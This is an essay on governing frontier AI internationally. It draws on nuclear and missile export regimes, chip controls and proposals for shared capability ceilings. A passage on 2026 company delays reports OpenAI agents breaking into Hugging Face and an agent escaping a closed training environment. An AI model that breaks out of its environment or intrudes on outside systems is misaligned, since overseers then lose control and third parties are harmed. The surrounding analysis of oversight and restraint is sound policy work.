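Exempting Malawi would carry almost no risk today, but a country can catch up in less time than usually passes between treaty meetings. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that China and the NATO countries have agreed to limit training compute, and that an outsider far behind them gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so he recommends that members be able to withdraw at four months' notice. An exemption would need to be reviewed about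 that often, and the ozone agreement's reviews, held every four years, would be much too infrequent.

Companies might also move their training to an exempt country, which is why Abungu and colleagues expect data centres in countries such as India to matter. They propose that developers in these countries assess the risks when they adapt the most advanced models. The assessments would be less demanding at first because these developers have fewer resources. But developers of models as capable as those at the frontier would need official approval before release if the assessment found a severe or very uncertain risk. This allows leniency where it does least harm, though an easy first assessment could miss a model that needs a stricter assessment.

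### Paying the extra costs

Several proposals copy the fund used in environmental agreements but not the unequal limits. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) suggests auctioning permits for computing power and spending some of the money on audits and safety testing in countries that lack them. It concedes that "Compute is not harm", because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while the same amount of computation can produce a weather model or a cyberweapon. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) proposes a centre for AI assistance modelled on the UN's network for climate technology.

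Such money could make a safety agreement more useful to poor countries. Cai and Guan, in *The Differentiated Global South*, argue that inclusion depends less on representation than on whether a country can evaluate models, regulate what its government buys, build datasets and get computing power. Kenya, for example, could claim the cost of ten safety testers and a secure laboratory, much as an Indian factory could claim the cost of new refrigeration equipment.

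Nobody could calculate a similar bill for China. Its extra cost would be the value of the frontier models it did not build, including any chance of overtaking the United States, and the two governments would never agree on a price. India falls in between, since a fund could pay for testing, and access to other countries' models might make up for part of what its developers gave up.

Abungu and colleagues also see a danger in the climate precedent. Developing countries obtained better terms partly by arguing that cutting emissions would hold back their growth. If they come to believe that they need highly capable AI to develop, they may support weaker safety rules or offer companies a place to train models with little oversight. Abungu and colleagues propose including these governments in the talks from the beginning and making sure they know AI's risks as well as its benefits.

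## What arms-supply regimes show about unequal rules

Climate agreements require less of countries that industrialised late, whereas agreements on nuclear weapons and missiles let countries that already had the technology keep it while the rest promised to go without. Some proposals for governing AI, including Belfield's "NPT for AI", borrow from the nuclear model. Critics argue that trailing states would not tolerate a permanent division into haves and have-nots, but most governments have tolerated one in nuclear weapons since 1970, so unequal rules can last under some conditions.

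### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and admit inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that they are not diverting material to bombs. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. In Article VI, members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

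Article IV is a close precedent for the right to AI that China claims. The right it recognizes belongs to states, unlike the right in the 1986 Declaration, and covers developing a technology as well as using it. But a state must exercise that right in keeping with its promise not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. China's 2023 Initiative does not make the equal right to AI depend on accepting any limit.

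The disarmament promise has no deadline. The world's warhead stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly because the Cold War ended, and all five recognised nuclear powers still have warheads. The other members initially had some leverage because the treaty ran for only 25 years. According to *A subtle call to greatness*, they gave that up in 1995, when American diplomats outmanoeuvred a large majority of states to extend the treaty indefinitely and without conditions.

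In May 2026 the treaty's review conference failed to agree on a final text for the third time in a row. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that disagreement over Iran ended the last attempt. The first draft included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely, but the fourth omitted it. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks. The Economist's *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up* (2026) calls hopes of progress at the Shenzhen summit that November "delusional".

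Even so, the treaty has 191 parties, and by the time of the conference only North Korea had announced that it was leaving. Nearly all the countries outside the five nuclear powers have kept their promises so far, but Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the five not to assume that this would continue if they did not keep theirs.

### How the supplier groups work

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members agree on conditions for nuclear exports. Its "trigger list" covers goods designed for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants. A country without recognised nuclear weapons can buy them only if it lets the IAEA inspect all its nuclear activities. A second list covers ordinary industrial goods that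 can also help to make a bomb. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, members added this list in 1992 after discovering how close Iraq had come to building a bomb.

The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987. Its strictest controls cover rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the American think tank CSIS, traces both numbers to a 1983 Pentagon working group. A specialist at a nuclear weapons laboratory had estimated that the lightest bomb a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh 450 to 1,000 kilograms. The group based the distance on Korea, the smallest region where it expected such missiles to spread.

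MTCR members should refuse nearly all exports above that line and may never export a factory for making such missiles. They judge exports of less sensitive parts case by case. The controls cover space rockets too, because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a warhead.

The line applies to what a missile could do, however its maker describes it. China's M-11 could carry about 800 kilograms for about 280 kilometres, which seems to fall short of the 300-kilometre line. With a load of 500 kilograms it would fly further than that, so the United States treated it as over the line, and in 1994 China accepted that way of measuring. AI regulators would face a similar problem with a model that passes a safety test but becomes dangerous after a user gives it a little more training.

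| | NPT | Nuclear Suppliers Group | MTCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 1970 | 1975 | 1987 |
| Members | 191 | 48 | 35 |
| Legally binding | Yes | No | No |
| Inspectors | IAEA | None of its own | None |
| China | Joined in 1992 | Joined in 2004 | Outside, but has promised to follow the guidelines |
| India | Outside | Outside, with a waiver since 2008 | Joined in 2016 |

Neither supplier group has a secretariat or can punish a member. Each government issues its own export licences and tells the others what it has refused. According to the MTCR's website, a member must consult before selling something that another member has refused to sell, so that members don't profit from each other's refusals. Both groups decide by consensus, so any member can keep a newcomer out.

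The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines carry over the inequality in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the five recognised nuclear powers are exempt from the condition that all nuclear activities be open to inspection. The group denies that its guidelines are discriminatory, on the grounds that members have to give the same assurances as outsiders when they import. This is true of members outside the five, such as Japan and Brazil.

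### What the controls achieved

In the 1980s Argentina was developing the Condor II, a missile meant to carry about 500 kilograms roughly 1,000 kilometres, with Egypt and Iraq as partners and European companies as suppliers. The MTCR made parts harder to buy, and Washington pressed President Carlos Menem to end the project. He cancelled it in 1991, and Argentina joined the MTCR two years later. Menem acted partly because his government was short of money and wanted better relations with the United States, but the controls made it easier to give up a project that was already struggling.

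South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons, gave up a space rocket that could have served as a missile, and joined both groups in 1995. Brazil ended a secret military nuclear programme, set aside its plans for large missiles and joined the MTCR the same year, but kept its civilian space programme. CSIS credits the MTCR with helping to stop or reverse missile programmes in Iraq, South Africa and Brazil. Iraq is a poor example, because it took a war and UN inspectors to destroy its long-range missiles.

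Other countries acquired missiles and nuclear weapons anyway. North Korea got Soviet-designed Scud missiles from Egypt around 1980, took them apart and learned to make its own. It then sold missiles and know-how to Iran and Pakistan. Pakistan's bomb depended partly on stolen designs for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch company, took the designs home to Pakistan and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

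The overall record suggests that the controls worked. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, counts ten countries that have built their own nuclear weapons. Seven had done so by 1974, two more had by 1990, and only North Korea has since. She attributes the slowdown largely to the suppliers' cartel, which stopped buyers from playing exporters off against each other. But the NPT took effect at almost the same time as the cartel, and some countries that could have built a bomb felt safe enough under American protection not to. With only ten cases, it is hard to separate these causes.

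Gheorghe's account of Romania also shows that the cartel at first failed to stop sales of sensitive equipment from its own member countries. Romania wanted shielded chambers for handling spent nuclear fuel, from which it could extract plutonium. It negotiated with American and French companies at the same time, and in 1978 it bought the chambers from the French one, which charged less and asked for looser inspections, even though France was a founding member of the NSG. Romania extracted some plutonium in 1985 but could not get the equipment to do so on a large scale.

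### India, from target to member

The controls that followed India's test seriously set back its nuclear and space programs. Canada ended nuclear cooperation, and the United States stopped supplying fuel for a power station it had helped build near Mumbai. India designed its own reactors but had too little uranium to run them at full power. In the early 1990s, the United States imposed sanctions on India's space agency for trying to buy rocket-engine technology from Russia. Russia delivered some engines but not the technology to make them, and India did not fly its own version successfully until 2014.

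India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. That year Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the prime minister, called the existing order "nuclear apartheid". The United States imposed more sanctions but changed its policy within a few years. It wanted India as a partner against a rising China, and American companies wanted to sell reactors to India. President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a nuclear deal in 2005.

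The deal could work only if the suppliers exempted India from their own rule. Their group had formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, but under heavy American pressure it granted the exemption in September 2008. India promised to keep its civilian and military programmes separate, open the civilian reactors to inspectors and continue its voluntary halt to testing. It did not have to join the NPT or give up any weapons.

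India joined the MTCR in June 2016. Before then, it had limited the range of BrahMos, a cruise missile it makes with Russia, to 290 kilometres. Nine months after joining, it tested a version that could fly about 450 kilometres. India also applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, but China blocked it, arguing that members should belong to the NPT. Gheorghe adds that China prefers to admit Pakistan, which has also refused to sign the treaty and buys reactors from China. India was still looking for support in June 2026, when Slovakia endorsed a "constructive approach" to its membership, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*.

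India complained for decades about the division into haves and have-nots, then asked to join the haves. Its complaint may have been sincere, but the waiver removed much of the practical harm, and India now has an interest in keeping the rules for others. China's conduct is just as awkward for its position on AI. It objects to exclusive groups in AI, but it belongs to one in the nuclear field and is using its veto to keep out India, a large developing country.

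### Why unequal rules last

A buyer is much more likely to obtain a forbidden item when there are more suppliers. If each supplier has an independent 10 percent chance of selling to a particular buyer, the buyer has a 27 percent chance of finding a seller among three suppliers and a 65 percent chance among ten. A cartel helps by keeping the number of willing sellers small, and the ban on exporting missile factories helps because each factory could become another supplier.

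Joining a supplier group can be a reward. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa gained respectability and a say in the rules when they joined the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), though the MTCR states that membership does not entitle anyone to technology. A group that admits countries after they change course gives the countries it targets a reason to change, and it turns possible sellers into members. But a larger group finds it harder to reach consensus.

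Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to force a few countries to comply, while most complied voluntarily as part of a bargain. The coercion and the bargain depend on each other. Suppose coercing one country takes 3 units of effort and the two powers are willing to put in 30. If 95 of 100 countries comply willingly, coercing the other five takes 15 units, which is within the limit. If only 80 comply, coercing the other 20 would take 60 units, and the system fails.

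Willing countries also need to believe that the powers will deal with the unwilling ones, because no country wants to be the only one in its region without a bomb. The powers also have to act together, since a country threatened by the United States could otherwise turn to Moscow. In a review of this argument in *Article Review Forum 68*, a collection introduced by Maddux (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti objected that it gives too little weight to the Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and to the balance of forces the Soviet Union had reached with the United States. On his account, the cooperation looks more like a product of its time and so harder to copy.

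Most members also benefit from the arrangement. A country that accepts inspections can buy reactors and fuel, and it has some assurance that its neighbours are not building bombs. Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites. The Carnegie Endowment has set out the argument that these benefits are not enough, and that nearly 200 states will stay motivated only if the few with nuclear weapons show they are willing to eliminate them. The record since 1995 suggests that resentment builds slowly and leads to failed conferences long before withdrawals.

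### What wears them down

New suppliers have done the most to weaken the missile controls. The United States refused to sell large armed drones to several Middle Eastern partners, and according to the Washington Institute, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Egypt and Iraq bought Chinese ones. Turkey built its own drone industry and now exports drones too. Iran and North Korea, both targets of the controls, supply drones and missiles to Russia.

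Members have also made exceptions for friends. After the MTCR began, the United States kept supplying Britain with submarine missiles far above the regime's threshold. India's waiver, the largest exception in the nuclear field, gave Pakistan an obvious argument for its own. Something similar is happening with AI chips. Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, reports that the July 2026 change in export controls opened the way for the Emirati government to get chips without a licence.

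The United States, the leading exporter, then loosened the rules for its own products. In 2017 it began asking its partners to relax the limits on drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). They had not agreed by 2020, when it decided to treat drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as less sensitive. In September 2025 it went further and began reviewing drone exports as it does fighter aircraft exports. That could allow the sale of more than 100 large drones to Saudi Arabia, according to a Reuters report cited in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, had warned in 2018 that such a change could help justify looser rules for missiles as well.

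There was a reasonable case for the change, since American refusals had not kept drones out of the region and Chinese sellers attached fewer conditions. But the United States had asked other countries to give up sales for the sake of security, then dropped the restriction when its own manufacturers were losing business. Allowing H200 sales to China in return for a share of the revenue invites the same criticism.

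Gheorghe predicts that the United States, Russia and China will find it harder to run a cartel together as their rivalry intensifies, and the deadlock over India fits her prediction. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* also argues that rivalry is eroding the system that superpower cooperation once supported.

### An unequal rule for AI

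Suppliers of AI hardware have a tighter monopoly than missile suppliers had in 1987. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. Controls on this hardware also continue to harm a country that has already bought some, because AI chips are outclassed within a few years and have to be replaced, while missiles remain dangerous for decades.

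China's position is the main weakness. The Soviet Union was outside the MTCR when the G7 founded it, and the spread of Soviet missiles was one of the regime's main targets. Russia joined in 1995, after the Soviet collapse, when it wanted Western money and space contracts. China is not in that position. It makes its own AI chips, refines most of the rare earths that other countries need, and publishes many of the best open-weight models. A group without China could limit how many chips China has but could not stop it from supplying everyone else, much as the MTCR could not stop China from selling drones.

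Model weights are harder to control than any missile part. Khan's stolen designs saved Pakistan years of work, but Pakistan still had to buy or make thousands of precise components. Someone who copies a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. A public release also supplies every country, not just one buyer as a missile sale does. If ten laboratories each had an independent 10 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model in a given year, there would be a 65 percent chance that everyone had one by the end of that year.

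Offering peaceful access in exchange would also be harder. A power reactor can run on uranium that is unsuitable for a bomb, so a country can have the electricity without the weapon. But an AI model that helps chemists design drugs may also help them design poisons. A supplier could keep the model on its own servers and sell only its use, as Russia does with the reactors it builds, owns and operates abroad. But after the American ban on foreign users in June 2026, customers abroad would want a firmer guarantee than a company's terms of service.

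The nuclear record suggests that an unequal AI rule is most likely to succeed if the United States and China enforce it together against others. For example, they could withhold the weights of models that help to make biological weapons and the hardware for the largest training runs, while selling everything else freely. Both countries would have reason to keep such models from terrorists and unstable governments. Kenya would give up little. India would probably demand to join the suppliers, and its record suggests that it would eventually be admitted. China would have to reconcile the rule with its promises to developing countries, but it has belonged to an exclusive group of nuclear suppliers for more than 20 years.

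An American-led rule that denies chips to China lacks this support from the other main supplier. It can last as long as Chinese factories produce far fewer AI chips than China needs, which McGuire forecasts will be the case at least through 2027. After that, its survival depends on how fast Huawei and its suppliers improve, and the controls give them a reason to improve faster. A ban on publishing model weights that does not include China would probably fail much sooner, because the best open models are close behind the closed ones.

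Even a joint rule on hardware would probably not last as long as the missile controls have. The energy needed to throw 500 kilograms 300 kilometres is the same as in 1987, but the computation needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today and the number falls by two-thirds every year. In less than a year, India's 38,000 chips would in principle be enough. After about four and a half years, 760 chips would be enough, which is roughly the amount at which American licensing of rented computing power now begins. The suppliers could keep lowering the limit to match, but each reduction would catch more universities and hospitals and give more governments a reason to leave.

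## Designs meant to meet the containment objection

An American-led limit that China rejects would be hard to maintain, so several proposals try to give countries that are behind a reason to accept a limit. The leader could stop first, or everyone could stop at the same level. The followers could get chips or models in exchange, or each side's promise could lapse if the other did not match it. The table continues the simplified example, in which the leader is at 100, the follower is at 80 and both gain 20 points a year.

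| Design | Leader after one year | Follower after one year | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 120 | 100 | Nothing |
| Leader waits at 100 until the follower reaches 95 | 105 | 100 | The follower's level |
| Common ceiling at 110 | 110 | 100 | Both levels |
| Common ceiling at 110, plus chips that raise the follower's speed to 30 points a year | 110 | 110 | Both levels and the use of the chips |
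| Leader stops for three months, then resumes because the follower has not joined | 115 | 100 | Whether the follower has stopped |

### Leader-first restraint

Leader-first restraint means the leading state limits itself before asking others to. In the second row, the leader waits nine months, and its lead shrinks from a year to three months. That would be hard to call containment, in intent or effect. Beijing could still worry about how the leader might use the arrangement later, since the leader alone decides when the wait ends.

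Washington would have more to worry about, because the follower needs only three months to cover the last 5 points. A leader that takes longer than that to notice and restart its training loses its entire lead. The follower also has a reason to hide its progress, for instance by releasing a model at 90 while keeping a better one for itself.

However, the follower may slow down once the leader stops. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown in the US alone would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. If half of the follower's 20 points a year came from copying, it would take 18 months to reach 95 instead of nine. That makes the design safer for the leader and less generous to the follower than it looks.

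Something similar happened with nuclear tests. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 and China about 40 when Congress halted American testing in 1992. China tested several more times before both countries signed a treaty banning all tests in 1996, less than two months after China's last one. The United States could wait because it kept the data from its earlier tests, and seismometers would detect most Chinese explosions. A lead in AI, by contrast, is worth much less after a year's pause.

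The real lead is also shorter than the one in the example. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who wrote in November that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The gap between open and closed models is about four months. A leader that wanted to keep a quarter of its lead, as in the table, could therefore wait three to nine months.

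### The company delays of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some work in 2026 without waiting for China. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reported on 9 September that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it paused training and testing of its most capable models that month, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment.

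Anthropic postponed the pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from building capabilities to safety-related projects. According to the Associated Press story *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei announced it 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, which was probably an awkward time to give investors this news.

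The delay probably had very little effect on capabilities, because Anthropic delayed only one training run and continued the rest of its research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. In the example, the leader would lose about 2.3 points from a complete six-week stop, but less than 0.2 from a three-day delay.

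These delays show that a leader will sometimes slow down without being forced to. They provide little evidence about whether it would give up its lead, which Amodei doesn't want to do.

### Amodei's plan for legislation

Two weeks before Amodei's second essay, Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what "pacing" would mean in practice. Amodei's answer has five parts. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies. The plan would also set a speed limit on AI that improves AI and require better safety and security for more capable models.

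The speed limit, the most specific part, would bar a company for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. He also stresses that the figures are medians of very wide ranges.

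Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version on itself. Lifland expects this to delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company keeps it up. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he recalls comparing the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the November essay, he thought he should have written 85 instead of 50.

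None of the five parts requires anything of China, and Amodei would keep the export controls. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Amodei backs three chip-control bills (Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). If the wait delayed American companies by two months but didn't delay China, a four-month American lead would shrink to two. The chip controls are meant partly to prevent this.

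A Chinese official would therefore see that the plan puts a real limit on American companies but never requires the leader to wait for anyone. The power to block models could also cause trouble later, because if it covered every model sold in the United States, an American agency could block Moonshot's on safety grounds, rightly or wrongly. Amodei wants a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, but this would help Moonshot only if foreign companies could use it too.

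### Common ceilings

The other November essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, comes closer to a common ceiling. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would share these limits, which could rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They want every frontier laboratory, which on its face includes DeepSeek, to commit to preserving human control. The proposal does not require chip controls. But as Constantin points out, Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

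They do suggest a measure of how well a model predicts text, called perplexity. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives it a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be set as a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, has the advantage of being a single number, and a developer can run the test without handing over the model's weights. But the score depends on the text. A model trained mainly on Chinese would do worse on English newspapers than on Chinese ones, and a model that had already seen the test text would do too well, so someone both countries trusted would have to keep the text secret. A company could also submit a model weaker than its best. And perplexity misses much of what people fear, since two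 models that predict text equally well may differ greatly at breaking into computer networks if one has had extra training in it.

The 2025 draft treaty against the premature creation of superintelligence, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, limits computation instead. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of groups of more than 16 H100s or equivalent chips. At 40 percent of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a developer could make little progress with a hidden group that small.

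A limit on computation can apply equally to every country and still stop the one that is behind from catching up. DeepSeek's V3 took about three times as much computation as the draft treaty allows, and American companies have trained much larger models since. Because the treaty would preserve access to existing models that are safe, the leader could keep its stronger model while the follower could not legally train one to match it. Better methods might close the gap within the limit, but the draft restricts research into those as well. For China to reach the same level, American companies would have to share their existing models, or the treaty would have to let Chinese companies catch up before the limit applied.

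Monitoring also raises the worry that information collected for a treaty could later be used against the country being monitored. The chip locations an inspector needs to verify compliance would also help an officer planning to disable the chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed location checks on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. China might accept monitoring devices if its own engineers helped design them and the United States had to install them too.

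Amodei proposes blocking models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is cruder, and a perfectly safe project could exceed it. But American and Chinese inspectors would have less room to fail each other's models unfairly, because they would be measuring a quantity rather than judging safety.

Someone would have to run these designs. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have called for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. If Washington and Beijing each had a veto over raising the ceiling, neither could use the body to move ahead alone. But either could also block an increase for reasons unrelated to safety, and a country such as Kenya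 would have no say.

### Trading restraint for access

A state that is behind in AI might accept a limit in return for chips, models or money. In 2024 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace", in which the United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and stop outsiders from undermining the rules. He modelled it on Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered nuclear technology for civilian use. India's 1974 nuclear test shows the risk of such trades, because it used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

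The trade is easiest with a country like Kenya, which has no plans to host training runs above the ceiling. It would promise not to host them, and anybody could see a data centre of that size on satellite photographs. In return, it would get guaranteed use of models below the ceiling. The supplier's promise is the weak part, as the American ban on foreign users in June 2026 showed.

The nuclear industry has a partial answer to that problem. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for countries whose supplier cuts them off for political reasons. A similar reserve for AI could hold copies of model weights in a neutral country, with enough chips to run them. Unlike uranium, the weights wouldn't be used up, but a thief could copy them.

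India would want chips more than access to someone else's model. Pax Silica already offers India American AI technology without requiring it to limit training. As long as that offer stands, India has little reason to accept a limit to get the same chips.

The trade is much riskier for the seller when the buyer is China. In the table, chips that raise the follower's speed to 30 points a year let it catch up with the leader at the ceiling after one year instead of 18 months. If the follower then left the agreement, it would gain 10 points a year on the leader. The seller could reduce the danger by delivering a small batch of chips after each inspection. Six months at the higher speed would give the follower 5 extra points, a quarter of the original gap, before the seller could stop deliveries.

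Beijing limited its own companies' purchases of the H200, so it may not value an offer of chips very highly either. It would probably ask for chip-making machines instead. Those would help China make its own chips for years, and the United States could not take back the knowledge China gained from them.

Such a bargain has little American support. In its essay on 2028, Anthropic urged the United States and its allies "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up". Washington has never asked China for a safety commitment in exchange for chips, so nobody knows what terms China would accept.

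### Commitments that lapse

A leader can protect itself from being overtaken by making its restraint conditional. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing, and the US government would look for ways to slow China down.

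Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks a domestic pause is useful mostly as a way to reach a deal.

The leader need not lose much by making an offer of this kind. In the example, it loses about 1.7 points for each month it stops, so it would lose 5 if China ignored a three-month offer. But if the offer is a mutual freeze, the follower gains by answering late, because it stops at 80 if it joins at once and at 85 if it joins on the last day. A better offer would require something the follower could do immediately without losing ground, such as registering its chips or admitting inspectors, and would let it continue up to the leader's level.

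Governments have tried conditional halts before. The Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviets resumed in February 1987. A 1992 American law banned US tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. Both governments could rely on seismometers to detect nuclear tests. No instrument can detect a training run from the other side of the world, so an American company that wanted to resume could claim that China was cheating, and the US government might struggle to disprove it.

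Under Lifland's fallback, a Chinese official would see an offer of equal restraint, followed by a plan to slow China down if it refused. The threat might make the offer more persuasive, but it would also give China a reason to keep building a domestic chip industry during the talks.

Restraint can also depend on how dangerous AI becomes instead of on what the other side does. In 2025, Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit large models and could order a pause if the risks became unacceptable. China would not have to give up anything until there was evidence of a threat. But the evidence might come too late, and China was not a founding member of the existing network of institutes.

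### How China has answered equal offers

In 2026, China objected mostly to plans that kept the chip controls. Stan reports that its commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted both to slow China down and to have its cooperation. Neither complaint would apply to a ceiling that bound both the US and China and ended the controls for members, but no American government has offered one.

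Other evidence bears on how China might respond to equal limits. Chinese scientists have signed joint red lines with Western colleagues, and Andrew Yao supported a worldwide ban on superintelligence. China accepted a nuclear test ban when it had far less testing experience than the United States, but it has refused to join talks on the size of nuclear arsenals. In July 2020 Fu Cong, who then ran arms control at the foreign ministry, said that China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. He was asking for leader-first restraint, though he could be fairly sure that the United States would not scrap thousands of warheads to test his offer.

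The speeches at the Hong Kong forum in December, which Faisal describes as a direct response to the November essays, give a better idea of which equal limit on both countries might appeal to Chinese experts. Gao Wen's objection would apply to a compute cap or a pause even if Washington dropped every chip control, but he made an exception for systems that change their own goals or exceed their original design. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human involvement or understanding, and Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Beijing would therefore be more likely to accept a ban on fully automated AI research, binding on both countries, than a general slowdown. Inspectors would have to look inside the laboratories to enforce the ban, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whether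 people or AI agents direct the research.

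## Whether China's position will change as it catches up

Chinese officials and experts have taken these positions while China was behind. If Chinese companies caught up, a freeze would no longer keep China in second place, and if they pulled ahead, it would keep the United States in second place. China might then object less to limits, or it might keep objecting because its leaders distrust American motives or have promised developing countries an equal right to AI. It might also begin to restrict others' access to AI while still talking about openness.

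### Why each prediction might hold

A follower's interest in limits depends on its speed as well as its position. The argument that China's objections will fade as it catches up considers only position, since it assumes that China objects because limits would fix its rank. Suppose the leader's AI capability is at 100 points and gains 20 a year, while the follower's is at 80 and gains 30. They draw level after two years. A freeze one month earlier would leave the follower less than a point behind, but it would also stop the follower from taking the lead. So a follower that expects to win has good reason to object until it overtakes the leader.

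China's rank in AI also doesn't explain its position today. A common ceiling on AI development helps whoever is behind, so a government that cared only about catching up should have been asking for one since 2023. China has not publicly proposed one. One reason may be that it wants something else from AI. Kyle Chan, a researcher who testified to a congressional committee in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers were aiming for a general-purpose technology to use in factories, hospitals and government offices, rather than human-level AI. A government with that aim would dislike a general slowdown whether it was six months behind or ahead.

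Distrust could also persist after China catches up, particularly if Washington tightened its chip controls as China got closer. And China would find it awkward to tell the 38 founding members of its AI organisation that they no longer had an equal right to develop AI. The prediction that China will restrict others is based on what leading countries usually do, including Britain in List's story of the ladder.

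### How close China is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) looks for the day when a publicly available closed model first matched the score of each major open-weight model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the level of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. Moonshot had been offering Kimi K3.1 Pro online since 23 October, when the gap was about 52 days.

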